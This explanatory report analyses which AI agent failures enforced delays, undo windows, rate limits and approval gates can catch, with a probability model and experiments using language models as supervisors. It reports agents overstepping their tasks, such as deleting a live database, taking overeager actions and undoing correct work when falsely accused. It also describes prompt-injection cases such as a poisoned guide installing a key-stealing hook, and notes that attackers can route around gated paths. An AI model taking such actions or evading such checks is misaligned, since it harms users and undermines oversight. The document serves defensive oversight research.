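# Which AI agent failures enforced delays can and cannot catch

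## What an enforced delay does and which failures it is meant to stop

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text. The model works towards a goal someone has given it, such as clearing an inbox or fixing a bug, by repeatedly reading information, deciding on a step and requesting it. An enforced delay is a waiting period that the surrounding system puts between one of these decisions and the moment its effect becomes final. The agent cannot shorten it, and the action becomes final when the time is up unless someone has objected.

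An enforced delay is meant to give a person or a second model time to notice a mistake and cancel the action. How often this works for AI agents is an open question. Nobody appears to have run a trial that varied the length of a delay on agent actions and counted the failures it caught, so most answers are inferred from theory, experiments on related safeguards, incident reports, records of deployed systems, and experience with delays in other fields.

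### From decision to commit point

An agent acts through tools, which are functions that a developer lets the model call for tasks such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. The standard example is a mail assistant, which appears in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the list of language-model risks maintained by the software-security non-profit OWASP. Suppose a user asks the assistant to answer a supplier's question about an invoice. The assistant calls its mail-reading tool, which adds the supplier's message to the model's input. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that names the "send" function and fills in the recipient, subject and body. So far nothing has happened outside the machine. Next, ordinary software around the model carries out the request with the user's permissions and hands the message to the mail service.

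The email may not have gone out yet. Gmail lets a user choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, as Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* explains. After that, the message cannot be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The end of the period is the commit point, after which whoever took the action can no longer withdraw it. If the reply contained another customer's prices, the result is a disclosure, meaning that information has reached someone who should not have it. Deleting the message afterwards does not undo that.

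The reviewer is the person or model that could notice a problem and cancel the action during the delay. Notice time is the time from the agent's action, or its request to act, until a reviewer realises that something is wrong. Gmail's longest Undo Send setting is 30 seconds, so the notice time has to be short enough to leave time to click "Undo".

### Four forms of delay

Despite its name, Gmail's "Undo Send" works by waiting before it sends a message, according to a guide to the setting from Fyxer, a company that sells an email assistant. The feature is therefore a hold, which is an enforced delay before an action takes effect. A hold is the cleanest form of enforced delay because a cancelled action leaves nothing to repair.

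An undo window is a period after an action during which someone can still reverse its effect. The most common version is the soft delete, which hides data at once but destroys it only when the window closes. If an agent empties the wrong folder on a shared drive with a 30-day bin, the owner has 30 days to notice and restore the files. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed architecture for agent systems, extends the idea to other actions. Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, changes a configuration or writes to a database, the system takes a snapshot of whatever the action will affect. It can restore the snapshot if a user, a monitoring alert or a later analysis identifies the action as harmful. This works only within the system's own domain, so *Parallax* relies on human approval for irreversible actions on the outside world. Unlike a hold, an undo window lets the action take effect immediately,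 so it can do harm until someone reverses it. If an agent deletes a shop's customer table, for example, the shop cannot take orders until someone restores it.

A rate limit caps how many actions, or how much of something, an agent can get through in a given time. It slows a series of actions but does not delay an action taken on its own. Suppose an attacker gets a mail assistant to forward 500 private emails, and the assistant is capped at ten messages an hour. Forwarding them all now takes 50 hours, so if a reviewer notices after two hours, about 20 emails have been lost instead of all 500. OWASP likewise reasons that a limit leaves more opportunity to discover bad actions through monitoring before the damage becomes significant. It classes rate limits as measures that reduce damage without preventing it, which seems right, because the first ten emails go out with no delay and the cap doesn't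 help if the one that mattered was among them.

The last form of delay, a waiting period for new content, comes earlier, before the agent has read the material. It bars an agent or program from using newly published material until it has been public for a set time. A coding agent might have to ignore any version of a software package less than a week old. If someone slips malicious code into a release, other people have that week to find it and get it withdrawn. The public reviews the material but never sees the agent's action, so a waiting period does nothing about an agent's own mistakes with old, trustworthy content.

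### Silence and the approval gate

People often discuss enforced delays together with approval gates, which hold an action until someone approves it. The two look alike on a screen, but if the reviewer is away, a delayed email is sent and a gated one stays in the outbox. A table in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), lists them as adjacent levels of automation. At the higher level, the system "allows the user a limited time to veto before executing an action"; at the next level down, it executes an action when the user approves it.

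In real products, delays and approval gates are easy to confuse. Cognition's documentation for its coding agent Devin describes a default wait of thirty seconds for feedback on a plan, after which Devin proceeds. That is a delay, although the heading above it reads "Waiting for Approval". Cognition's *Devin 2.1* describes a mixed rule in which Devin waits for approval when it is unsure of its plan and otherwise proceeds. The code editor Cursor has a timer that treats silence as a refusal, which makes it closer to an approval gate. In the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a reply to a user's complaint explains that a request to switch modes expires after 15 seconds and that, if the user is in another window, the agent is told that the user rejected the switch.

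A system can also hold an action without a timer. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps an agent's doubtful file changes and network requests from taking effect while the agent continues working on a private copy of the files. A human or a language model eventually releases or refuses each one. No action takes effect just because time has passed, so the design is again closer to an approval gate than to a hold in the sense used here.

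### Four classes of failure and the two questions behind them

Discussions of what a delay might catch tend to name four kinds of failure:

- plain mistakes and misread instructions;
- actions prompted by malicious content that the agent read;
- harm that builds up slowly;
- harm that is complete in an instant.

These four labels are useful, but they overlap. Two describe what caused the action (a mistake or malicious content) and two describe how fast the harm arrives (slowly or instantly), so any incident can fall into two classes at once.

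| | Complete in an instant | Builds up slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A coding agent deletes a live database | An assistant misreads a tax rule and files a few invoices wrongly every day |
| Malicious content | An incoming email induces a mail assistant to forward private messages | A planted note in an agent's memory makes it leak a little in each session |

The deletion at the software company PocketOS, for example, belongs in the top left cell.

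The cause of a damaging action affects whether a reviewer can recognise it as wrong. Malicious content usually works by prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in the content as if its user had given them. OWASP's list of triggers for damaging actions separates this from ordinary malfunction, such as a model making something up. (OWASP's newer edition ranks the overall risk third, up from sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.) Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, likewise has one defence that scans what the agent reads and another that checks what it does. It also describes a separate pattern of "overeager" actions, where the model takes an initiative that the user never intended.

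The person who gave an instruction can often spot an honest mistake by comparing the action with what they asked for. An attacker, however, has an incentive to make the action look routine. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an agent setting up a software project reads an online guide that tells it to install a pre-commit hook, a small script that runs whenever someone records a change to the code. Many legitimate projects use such hooks. This one tries to send the user's private key to the attacker, but that becomes apparent only when the hook runs. A reviewer might well see nothing wrong with the installation, whether they had ten minutes to inspect it or ten hours.

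The contrast has exceptions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of an error. The agent's rollback is a plain mistake, with no attacker involved. But a delay would probably not help much if the same user reviews the rollback, because that user believes the accusation and expects the change.

How quickly harm occurs affects whether there is still time to stop it. When the harm is complete at the commit point, a hold helps only if it lasts longer than it takes someone to notice the problem. Short holds are poorly suited to slow harm, even though most of it is still to come when someone notices. If an agent files invoices wrongly, for example, each one looks unremarkable and goes through after its own delay. By the time the pattern is visible, the holds on the early invoices will have expired weeks earlier. Rate limits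 and long undo windows are more likely to help in such cases.

### What has to go right

For a delay to stop a harmful action, five things must all happen:

1. The action passes through the delay.
2. Someone looks at it in time.
3. They judge correctly that it is wrong.
4. They can cancel it.
5. The harm has not yet occurred.

The list can be the basis for a simple formula because the whole arrangement fails if any one item is missing.

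A delay's coverage is the share of harmful actions that pass through it, and it is easy to overestimate. Google describes the cancellation period as a setting in Gmail on a desktop computer, so an agent that sends messages to a mail server another way may bypass it. Hempel and colleagues point out that safeguards attached to an agent's declared tools miss scripts that the agent writes and runs itself. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested approval gates in several agent frameworks and found that when an agent requests two actions in the same step and only one has a gate, the gate pauses that action while the other goes ahead. The user sees a run waiting for permission, but an email may already have been sent. The tests covered approval gates, but a timed delay built the same way would presumably have the same flaw.

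Attention declines during monitoring, so the FAA standard advises against giving anyone a pure monitoring task for more than 20 minutes at a time. It also notes that a person watching one critical function can respond to a malfunction within a second, while someone busy with another task takes several seconds. By that measure, a 30-second hold gives a reviewer at the screen plenty of time, but it gives almost none to a reviewer who started the agent and went off to do something else.

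Reviewers' decisions also depend on what they are shown. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Part of the gap may exist because single requests are more often harmless, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. If it doesn't, a delay that shows a reviewer one command at a time will catch fewer failures than one that shows the whole plan.

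Cancelling requires a working control and a person with the authority to use it. The FAA standard divides failure handling into detection, diagnosis, prognosis and compensation, and a reviewer can do the first three and still have no way to do the fourth. An undo window adds the risk that the harm happens while the window is open. For example, a snapshot can restore a deleted file but can't help with a password that someone has already copied. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agent actions by how reversible they are and includes a class for actions that nothing can compensate.

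Who should be able to cancel an agent's actions, and who must clean up after them, is partly a question of governance. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing agents includes a principle of interruptibility, under which human operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. The report says developers should build the override outside the agent's reasoning loop, and deployers should decide when someone should intervene. It assigns responsibility for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both.

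In practice, the principle needs a waiting time, at least for actions that reach outsiders, although it doesn't prescribe one. In the invoice example, the mail provider can hold the reply in the outbox for as long as its rules allow, but once the supplier has read it, neither the provider nor the user's employer can make the supplier forget what it said.

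## When a delay can stop a harm in principle

Turning the five conditions into probabilities and multiplying them gives a rough idea of how often a delay will work. The following formula is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data from real agents:

chance of a catch = c × p × t

- c is coverage, the share of harmful actions that pass through the delay.
- p is the chance that a reviewer who looks at a harmful action judges correctly that it is wrong.
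- t is the chance that noticing and cancelling both finish before the delay ends.

The factor t covers three of the conditions: someone has to look, have a working way to cancel, and use it before the harm occurs.

Suppose that c is 0.9, p is 0.6 and t is 0.8. The product is about 0.43, so the delay stops 43 of every 100 harmful actions. Of the other 57, 10 are never delayed, 36 are delayed but look fine to the reviewer, and 11 look wrong but the reviewer gets to them too late.

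If the delay grows without limit, t rises to 1 at best, and the product rises to 0.54. An infinite delay therefore saves only the 11 actions that the reviewer was too slow to stop. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 with no extra time would do slightly better, at 0.58. These values are made up, and experiments on reviewers give a better estimate of p. But whatever the values, the chance of a catch can't exceed c × p, however long the delay. It will be lower if the reviewer never opens some of the held actions, because then t never reaches 1.

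A longer delay can help more if the extra time improves the reviewer's judgement or brings in more reviewers. A reviewer with an hour might run a test or check with the person who gave the instruction. If two reviewers each have a 0.6 chance of spotting the problem, and they make mistakes independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 0.84. Assuming independence is optimistic, since two people who read the same misleading summary will probably both believe it.

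Extra time could also make judgement worse. An agent that requests 20 actions an hour has 20 waiting at any moment under a one-hour hold and 480 under a one-day hold. Someone with 480 actions to review might well read each one less carefully, in which case p would fall as t rose.

### The same reasoning in physical security

Engineers who protect buildings have long reasoned this way. *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness* (Gordon and Wyss, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, treats detecting an intruder as a series of steps in which a sensor has to work, the alarm has to reach the guards' station, and someone there has to assess it. The guards then have to arrive before the intruder finishes. In one example, an intruder needs 1 minute to cross a fence, 20 to get through a portal and 9 to open a vault, while the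 guards take 30 minutes to respond. If the first alarm goes off when the intruder is halfway through the portal, the intruder needs only 19 more minutes and the guards arrive too late.

Aragon's slides, *Physical Protection System Design* (2013), describe the principle of timely detection, which requires the response to take less time than the intruder still needs after the first alarm. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) reports a related principle from the textbook writer Mary Lynn Garcia, that "delay without detection is not effective". For computer security, Winn Schwartau writes the rule as P > D + R, meaning the delay a protection provides must exceed the time needed to detect and react to an attack.

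A hold's clock starts when the agent makes a request, whether or not anyone is watching. If an alert reaches the reviewer in the ninth minute of a ten-minute hold, the reviewer has only the remaining time to stop the action.

Attackers can also choose their route, so coverage, c, can be lower for attacks than for honest mistakes. Suppose an agent has ten ways to send data out and nine of them have a hold. If an honest mistake is equally likely on each route, c is 0.9. An attacker who knows about the unguarded route can use it every time, which makes c zero for that attacker. Aragon therefore calls for timely detection along every path an adversary could take. An average value of c is reasonable for honest mistakes but can be badly misleading for attacks.

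### When a rate limit reduces harm

Rate limits need separate treatment because they don't delay individual actions. How much harm they prevent depends on what makes someone notice the problem.

If an agent corrupts 100 records an hour and someone notices after ten days, 24,000 records are wrong. A cap of 10 records an hour would have reduced that to 2,400. But if nobody notices until 5,000 records are wrong, perhaps because that is when many customers start to complain, the cap delays discovery from 50 hours to 500 and does not reduce the number of wrong records. It even makes matters worse, because the earliest bad records stay in use ten times as long.

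| What makes someone notice | Bad records at 100 an hour | Bad records at 10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A check after ten days | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| The 5,000th bad record | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Whichever of these comes first | 5,000 | 2,400 |

OWASP argues that a rate limit leaves more time for monitoring. This is true when the monitoring follows a fixed schedule, such as a weekly audit, but not when the harm has to reach a certain size before anyone can see it.

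Software engineers face both situations when they release a new version to a small share of users first, a practice called canarying. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If 5% of traffic goes to that version, the overall error rate is 1%. This calculation assumes that detection and rollback take about as long as they would after a full release, much like the ten-day check. However, the chapter notes that the errors become "barely visible" in the overall traffic. Plotting errors separately for each version makes the fault obvious again. The equivalent for an agent would be to sample its own records instead of watching the error rate of the whole database. Even then, a capped agent takes longer to produce enough records for a meaningful sample.

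Limiting how fast an agent can make attempts is also different from limiting how many it can make. A limit on the number of attempts reduces the danger directly. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models an agent's run as a series of attempts. Each attempt may complete the task, stop safely, have an effect outside the permitted scope, or lead to another attempt. In one of Bouke's examples, each attempt has a 1% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of having an out-of-scope effect. With ten attempts, the chance of such an effect is about 9%. By the same formula, it rises to 50% if the agent can keep trying forever.

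In Bouke's model, an hourly cap doesn't change the eventual number of attempts, so it helps only if the slower pace gives a monitor more chance to end the run. If a monitor had an 8% chance of ending the run at each attempt, the 50% would fall to 10%. A monitor that observes but cannot stop the agent has no effect on the outcome.

An hourly cap also does not stop a single permitted action that does all the damage, such as deleting the customer table. Limiting the size of each action deals with that case, but not with harm that builds up through many small actions. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes that when customer-service agents can issue refunds up to a ceiling, many refunds below it can still add up to a large loss.

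*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a cumulative budget instead. The system scores each resource by how much damage it exposes and deducts that score before every action. Any agent that takes over part of the task inherits the amount already spent. Since time doesn't refill the budget, an agent with a budget for 1,000 records stops at 1,000 even if nobody has noticed a problem. Someone would then presumably have to grant more, which makes an exhausted budget work like an approval gate.

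### What counts as undoing an action

Unlike a hold, an undo window helps only if the mistake can be repaired after someone notices it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines recoverability as the chance of detecting the harm multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected. The chance of remedying the harm is easy to overestimate.

Classical research on automated planning treated actions as either reversible or not. According to *POLAR* (2026), an action counted as reversible if some sequence of further actions could restore the starting state, while later work treats reversibility as a matter of degree. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides reversibility into five classes, R0 to R4. The examples below are tools for the version-control program Git and the database program SQLite, with the paper's provisional classes.

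| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Viewing pending changes in Git |
| R1, restorable | The old state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Recording a change in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Creating a database table |
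| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Clearing the list of changes ready to record in Git |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it | Never act without explicit authorisation | Changing rows in a database |

An action's class measures how far someone can reverse it, but is a poor guide to how bad it is. A compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

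Exact restoration has three requirements. The system must have recorded the old state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. Outside parties must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For example, a log of every change an agent made to a price list might meet the first requirement, but it isn't enough if whoever is restoring the list can't edit it, or if a customer has already ordered at the wrong price.

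Compensation is weaker than restoration because the user accepts some difference from the original state, as long as it does limited harm. Waghmare and Sufi give a small example from SQLite, where deleting a newly created table with automatic numbering leaves behind an empty internal table, which is harmless for most users. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives a more visible case, in which someone sends a cancellation message after an erroneous notification, and the recipient ends up reading both. The paper proposes an interface that previews which steps an undo would restore and marks the effects it can't automatically compensate for, so that users don't assume everything is reversible.

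Disclosure always belongs in R4, because it fails the third requirement for restoration and no later action can make up for it. Waghmare and Sufi let organisations lower the class of other actions if they can show, for instance, that a reliable backup exists, but they don't allow this for disclosure. Resetting the agent doesn't undo a disclosure either. *Revisable by Design* separates an agent's internal state, such as its context and beliefs, from its effects on the world. If a developer returns the agent to its state before it sent an email, the email will still be in the recipient's inbox.

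It is not always clear whether an action should count as disclosure. If an agent changes a calendar entry and the calendar notifies a guest, someone outside has learned about the change. Waghmare and Sufi classify a change with an incidental notification by whether the change itself is recoverable, but they concede that a reviewer who counts every notification as disclosure could reasonably choose a higher class.

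### How many tools allow an undo

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the remaining 203, they put more than half (115) in R4, the irreversible class, and only 31 in R1. If these figures are roughly right, undo windows are useful in fewer cases than people familiar with "Undo" buttons might expect.

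The labels may not be very reliable, though. They are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the registry. Of the 73 that differed, 67 gave a worse class, although the review was not independent and does not measure accuracy. R1 labels, which claim exact restoration, held up worst. The sample included all 31 R1 tools, and the review left only one in that class.

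The counts also don't show how often agents do irreversible things. The registry lists each tool once, however much agents use it, and classifies it by its broadest effect. The R4 label for changing database rows includes edits that are easy to reverse with a saved copy.

Labels like these affect coverage if a system uses them to decide which actions to hold. The Model Context Protocol lets the maker of a tool mark it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared such marks with their own labels for 481 tools, using a rule that asks for approval from R2 upwards. The marks would let 20 tools through without approval where the draft labels require it, and would stop 41 where the labels don't. If the draft labels are right about those 20, a hold that relied on the marks would miss them however long it lasted. (Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded attacks through a gate built on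 their classes, a separate question from whether recovery works.)

### When undoing destroys later work

Another problem with undo windows is that restoring the old state can erase work someone else has done since, as Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests show.

In the simplest test, an agent edited a text file and a person then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the test file. A more cautious rule, which restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit, kept the person's work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to work out who changed what, removed the agent's edit and kept the person's in all four files. When both had edited the same line, the merge left the conflict for a human to resolve.

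In the Git test, the usual command for undoing a commit (a recorded change) worked when the agent's commit was the latest one. If a colleague had added a commit afterwards, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. The command also failed to restore everything when a merge was in progress, because it lost the markers Git uses to track the merge.

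In SQLite, an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the user's row. Comparing the database only with its earlier state would not have revealed the loss.

SQLite's rollback command could not reverse changes to existing rows, because the tool made each change final before reporting back. Restoring a row required saving its old values in advance and checking that nobody had changed it again in the meantime.

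The browser tests checked whether text lost when an agent closes a tab comes back when the tab is reopened. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor didn't come back in any of them. Text that the page had saved on the computer after every keystroke came back in all three. Closing a tab may therefore be harmless or destructive depending on the page and the browser, and a label attached to the action's name can't show which.

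These were small tests of specific claims about recovery, run on artificial files. They can't show how often an undo fails in real use, and they left out simultaneous edits, which would probably make recovery harder. But one clear case is enough to show that a successful restore can itself do damage.

Long undo windows have a drawback that holds don't. The longer a window stays open, the more other people build on the changed state, and the more of their work a full restore would erase. A long window would be most useful against slow harm, so a system that relies on one needs a way to remove the bad changes and keep the good ones.

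*Parallax*, which describes an architecture that takes a snapshot before each destructive action, claims that no action within the system's own domain is truly irreversible. That seems too strong. Without a check for later edits, restoring a snapshot would erase them, the same loss as in Waghmare and Sufi's test.

Storage also limits how long a change can be undone. By default, the reference software keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. If snapshots expire once either limit is reached, an agent that makes ten destructive changes an hour leaves only ten hours to undo each one.

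*Parallax* lists emails, published messages and requests to other companies' services as effects that snapshots can't reverse. A hold can help with those actions, but an undo window can't.

People often discover a mistake because something breaks, but during a hold nothing has broken yet. A shop owner might notice a deleted customer table when orders stop coming in. During a hold, the table is still there and orders still arrive, so the reviewer has to recognise the mistake from the request alone. Notice times from real incidents may therefore be too optimistic as a guide to t for a hold, even when they are a fair guide for an undo window.

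### Predictions by cause and speed

The model and the reversibility classes together suggest which form of delay could help with each combination of cause and speed, as shown in the table below. If reviewers turn out to recognise actions prompted by malicious content about as often as honest mistakes, the predictions in the bottom row are too pessimistic. If slow harm is usually noticed only after it has grown large, the right-hand column overstates how much rate limits help. If reviewers rarely look at held actions before the hold expires, the left-hand column overstates how much holds help.

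| | Complete in an instant | Builds up slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A hold could help if a reviewer is at hand and can compare the action with the instruction. An undo window could help if the old state is on record and no outsider has seen the change. A rate limit does nothing when one action does all the damage. | A rate limit could help if someone checks on a schedule. A long undo window could help if the repair keeps later work. A short hold does little, because each action looks normal. |
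| Malicious content | A hold could help only if the action looks wrong before it runs. A waiting period could help if the content is public and other people find the problem first; it does nothing about a private email. An undo window can restore damaged data but can't reverse a disclosure. | A rate limit could reduce how much leaks or goes wrong before a scheduled check. A waiting period could help under the same conditions as for instant harm. An undo window can repair altered records but can't recover leaked ones. |

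## Experiments on catching honest mistakes before an action takes effect

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026, some with language models as reviewers and others with people, bear on how often reviewers recognise an agent's honest mistakes when nobody is attacking it. They mostly measure p, the reviewer's judgement, and provide less evidence about t, which depends on timing.

### Visible slips and misread instructions

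How easily a reviewer can recognise a mistake depends on what they have to know. A visible slip, such as an email addressed to the wrong customer or a deletion in the wrong folder, conflicts with something the reviewer can see or remember. A misread instruction produces an action that looks like a reasonable way to do what the user asked, so the reviewer can tell it is wrong only by knowing what the user wanted.

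Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out old project files. If the agent asks to delete the payroll folder, almost anyone will see the problem within seconds. If it asks to delete every project file unopened for a year, the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the user meant cancelled projects. The user might catch this during a hold, but a colleague covering for them, or a second model with only the written instruction, probably wouldn't.

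Which mistakes a reviewer can catch also depends on how much detail they see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one action. "Email the invoice to the supplier" looks right in a plan even if the agent later fills in the wrong address. Misread instructions are often easier to catch in a plan, which can reveal a misunderstanding that isn't visible in a single delete command.

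Reviewers may not agree on the right decision for some actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by whether they were too risky to run without asking. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels were about risk rather than mistakes, but the result suggests that two careful reviewers would cancel somewhat different sets of held actions.

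### A model reviewer before each irreversible action

The experiment that most resembles a hold uses a model as the reviewer. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates the back office of an online retailer, where small language models handle support tickets, refunds, cancellations, stock and customer emails. The tasks contain traps typical of office work. In a late-delivery case, the worker model has to find the current compensation policy instead of an outdated one, deduct earlier refunds and avoid confusing the customer with a namesake. It may also need to read a memo with an innocuous title that changes the promised delivery dates during a strike. Ordinary software, rather than a model, checks the final result exactly, down to the cent for each refund.

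Five actions count as irreversible: issuing a refund, cancelling an order, sending an email, adjusting stock and declaring the task complete. Before each one, the software shows a supervisor model the task, everything the worker has done so far and the pending action. The supervisor can let the action proceed or replace it with another. It can intervene only once per run, it can't send the worker instructions, and nobody tells it whether the run will fail. After an intervention, the worker sees the result of the new action and continues alone.

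Because the supervisors watch recordings rather than live work, the software can measure what each intervention achieved. It restores the office to its state just before the pending action, carries out the replacement and lets the worker finish the task, repeating this process five times. It then does the same with the worker's original action, as a placebo. If the worker succeeds four times out of five after the replacement and once out of five after the placebo, the intervention scores 60 percentage points. Subtracting the placebo's success rate removes the successes the worker would have had anyway.

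Five supervisors each saw 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Rise in success on failing runs (points) | False alarms on succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
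| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

The supervisors intervened in almost every failing run but raised success by only 31 to 46 points. A supervisor may have replaced a harmless action without finding the mistake, or flagged the right problem but chosen a poor remedy. Some runs also contained several mistakes that no single action could repair.

The high intervention rate doesn't seem to come from indiscriminate caution, since even the supervisor with the most false alarms left 17 of the 25 succeeding runs alone. The supervisors also don't seem to have relied on recognising the strongest worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash. This was the more worrying possibility because Qwen produced 18 of the 25 succeeding runs and none of the failing ones, so a supervisor could have scored well by trusting anything in its style. When Canale and Soulis tested this by adding more successes from the weaker workers,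 the supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of the weaker workers' successes and 18% of Qwen's. Supervisors that trusted Qwen's style would be expected to show the opposite pattern.

The scores also measure task completion, so they may understate how much damage these supervisors could prevent by blocking actions, which the experiment doesn't measure directly. Suppose a supervisor replaces a mistaken €500 refund with a request to read the policy, and the worker then gets the refund right but forgets the confirmation email. The run counts as a failure even though the supervisor stopped the mistaken refund. A reviewer using an ordinary hold would just cancel the refund, and could cancel other actions later.

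### One refund case, step by step

Canale and Soulis describe in detail one case from a companion test. In that test, 13 models review a complete run, knowing that it failed, and choose one action to change at any step.

1. A customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The worker looks up the orders and issues a series of refunds, the last four for €134.10, €26.55, €26.97 and €2.66.
2. At step 43 it emails the customer about the compensation.
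3. At step 44 it declares the task complete.
4. The checking software accepts the refunds but rejects the run because the email is missing or incomplete.

Nine of the 13 models replaced the email. The worker then succeeded in four or five of its five continuations, compared with one in five after the original email. Three models went back to step 34 and made the worker look up an order, which led to between one and three successes, compared with none for the placebo.

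Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model with the highest score as a live supervisor, changed a correct €2.66 refund to €12.26. All five continuations after that change failed. When the software replayed the worker's original refund instead, the worker succeeded in three out of five.

The faulty email went to the right customer, addressed the right subject, and followed the correct refunds. Whether the delay lasted a minute or an hour, a reviewer would have needed to know what the email had to contain to catch the mistake. Blocking the email would have left the customer without a correct message, and changing the refunds would have made things worse.

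### Diagnosing a failure and preventing one

A model that can explain a failure can't always prevent it. On the same 62 failing runs, GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it saw the whole run afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised live. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5 to 23 points.

Hindsight probably accounts for part of this. In the live test, a supervisor can intervene only once and has to decide at each action whether to do so, without knowing what comes next. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early, on average about a third of the way through a run. In 40% of runs, it intervened before the step it named in its later diagnosis.

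It also made the worker read a document or an order, instead of redoing the pending action, in 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After an early reminder to read the policy, the worker could still make the same mistake 20 steps later, when the supervisor had no interventions left. The restriction to irreversible actions doesn't explain the gap, because in 90% of its valid diagnoses, GPT-6.1 Sol named a step where it could also have intervened live.

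An ordinary hold would let a reviewer intervene repeatedly, so the gap might be smaller in practice. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference. Still, the result is a reason to test a model reviewer on pending actions rather than rely on how well it explains past failures.

### More reasoning time for a model

A longer hold mainly gives a model reviewer time for more reasoning. The two highest-scoring live supervisors produced about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens (fragments of words) per check, while GPT-6.1 Sol produced about 1,000. These are different models, so the amount of reasoning may not explain the difference in their scores.

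The post-hoc test is a cleaner comparison because each model reviewed the same failures with different amounts of reasoning. With about 12 times as many reasoning tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points. With a similar proportional increase, GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 40.6 to 45.2, a difference small enough to be chance. Extra time might help some model reviewers a great deal and others hardly at all, at least when they start from a known failure.

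### Missing actions and other limits

A hold on individual actions can't catch an omission, such as a worker forgetting to issue a refund, because there is no request to hold. *ReplayRCA* partly deals with this by treating the declaration that a task is complete as an irreversible action, which gives the supervisor a last chance to notice what is missing.

Omissions were among the easier failures to repair afterwards. In the 12 runs with a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email, the 13 models raised success by about 74 points on average. In the six runs where the only error was a refund the worker should not have issued, they raised it by about 32 points.

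*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares confirmation during a task with confirmation only at the end, using errors from real agent failures. In one, a shopping agent fails to replace an out-of-stock item. Holding only the payment would not reveal the missing item unless the payment screen also listed what the user had ordered.

*ReplayRCA* made the supervisor's job easier than usual because the software showed the supervisor every irreversible action and waited for an answer. The results therefore measure the supervisor's judgement, but not how long the supervisor would take to notice an action.

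The failures were also ones the worker tended to repeat. Canale and Soulis kept a failing run only if the worker had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task, and succeeded in no more than one of five continuations when restarted at its first irreversible action. This removes most one-off slips, such as a mistyped amount that the worker would get right on the next try. In most of the remaining failures, the worker overlooked or misapplied information, which is closer to misreading an instruction.

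The failing workers were all small models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, but 210 first attempts produced only three repeatable failures, none of which passed the restart test. Stronger agents may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but this experiment doesn't show whether their remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

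### When someone wrongly blames correct work

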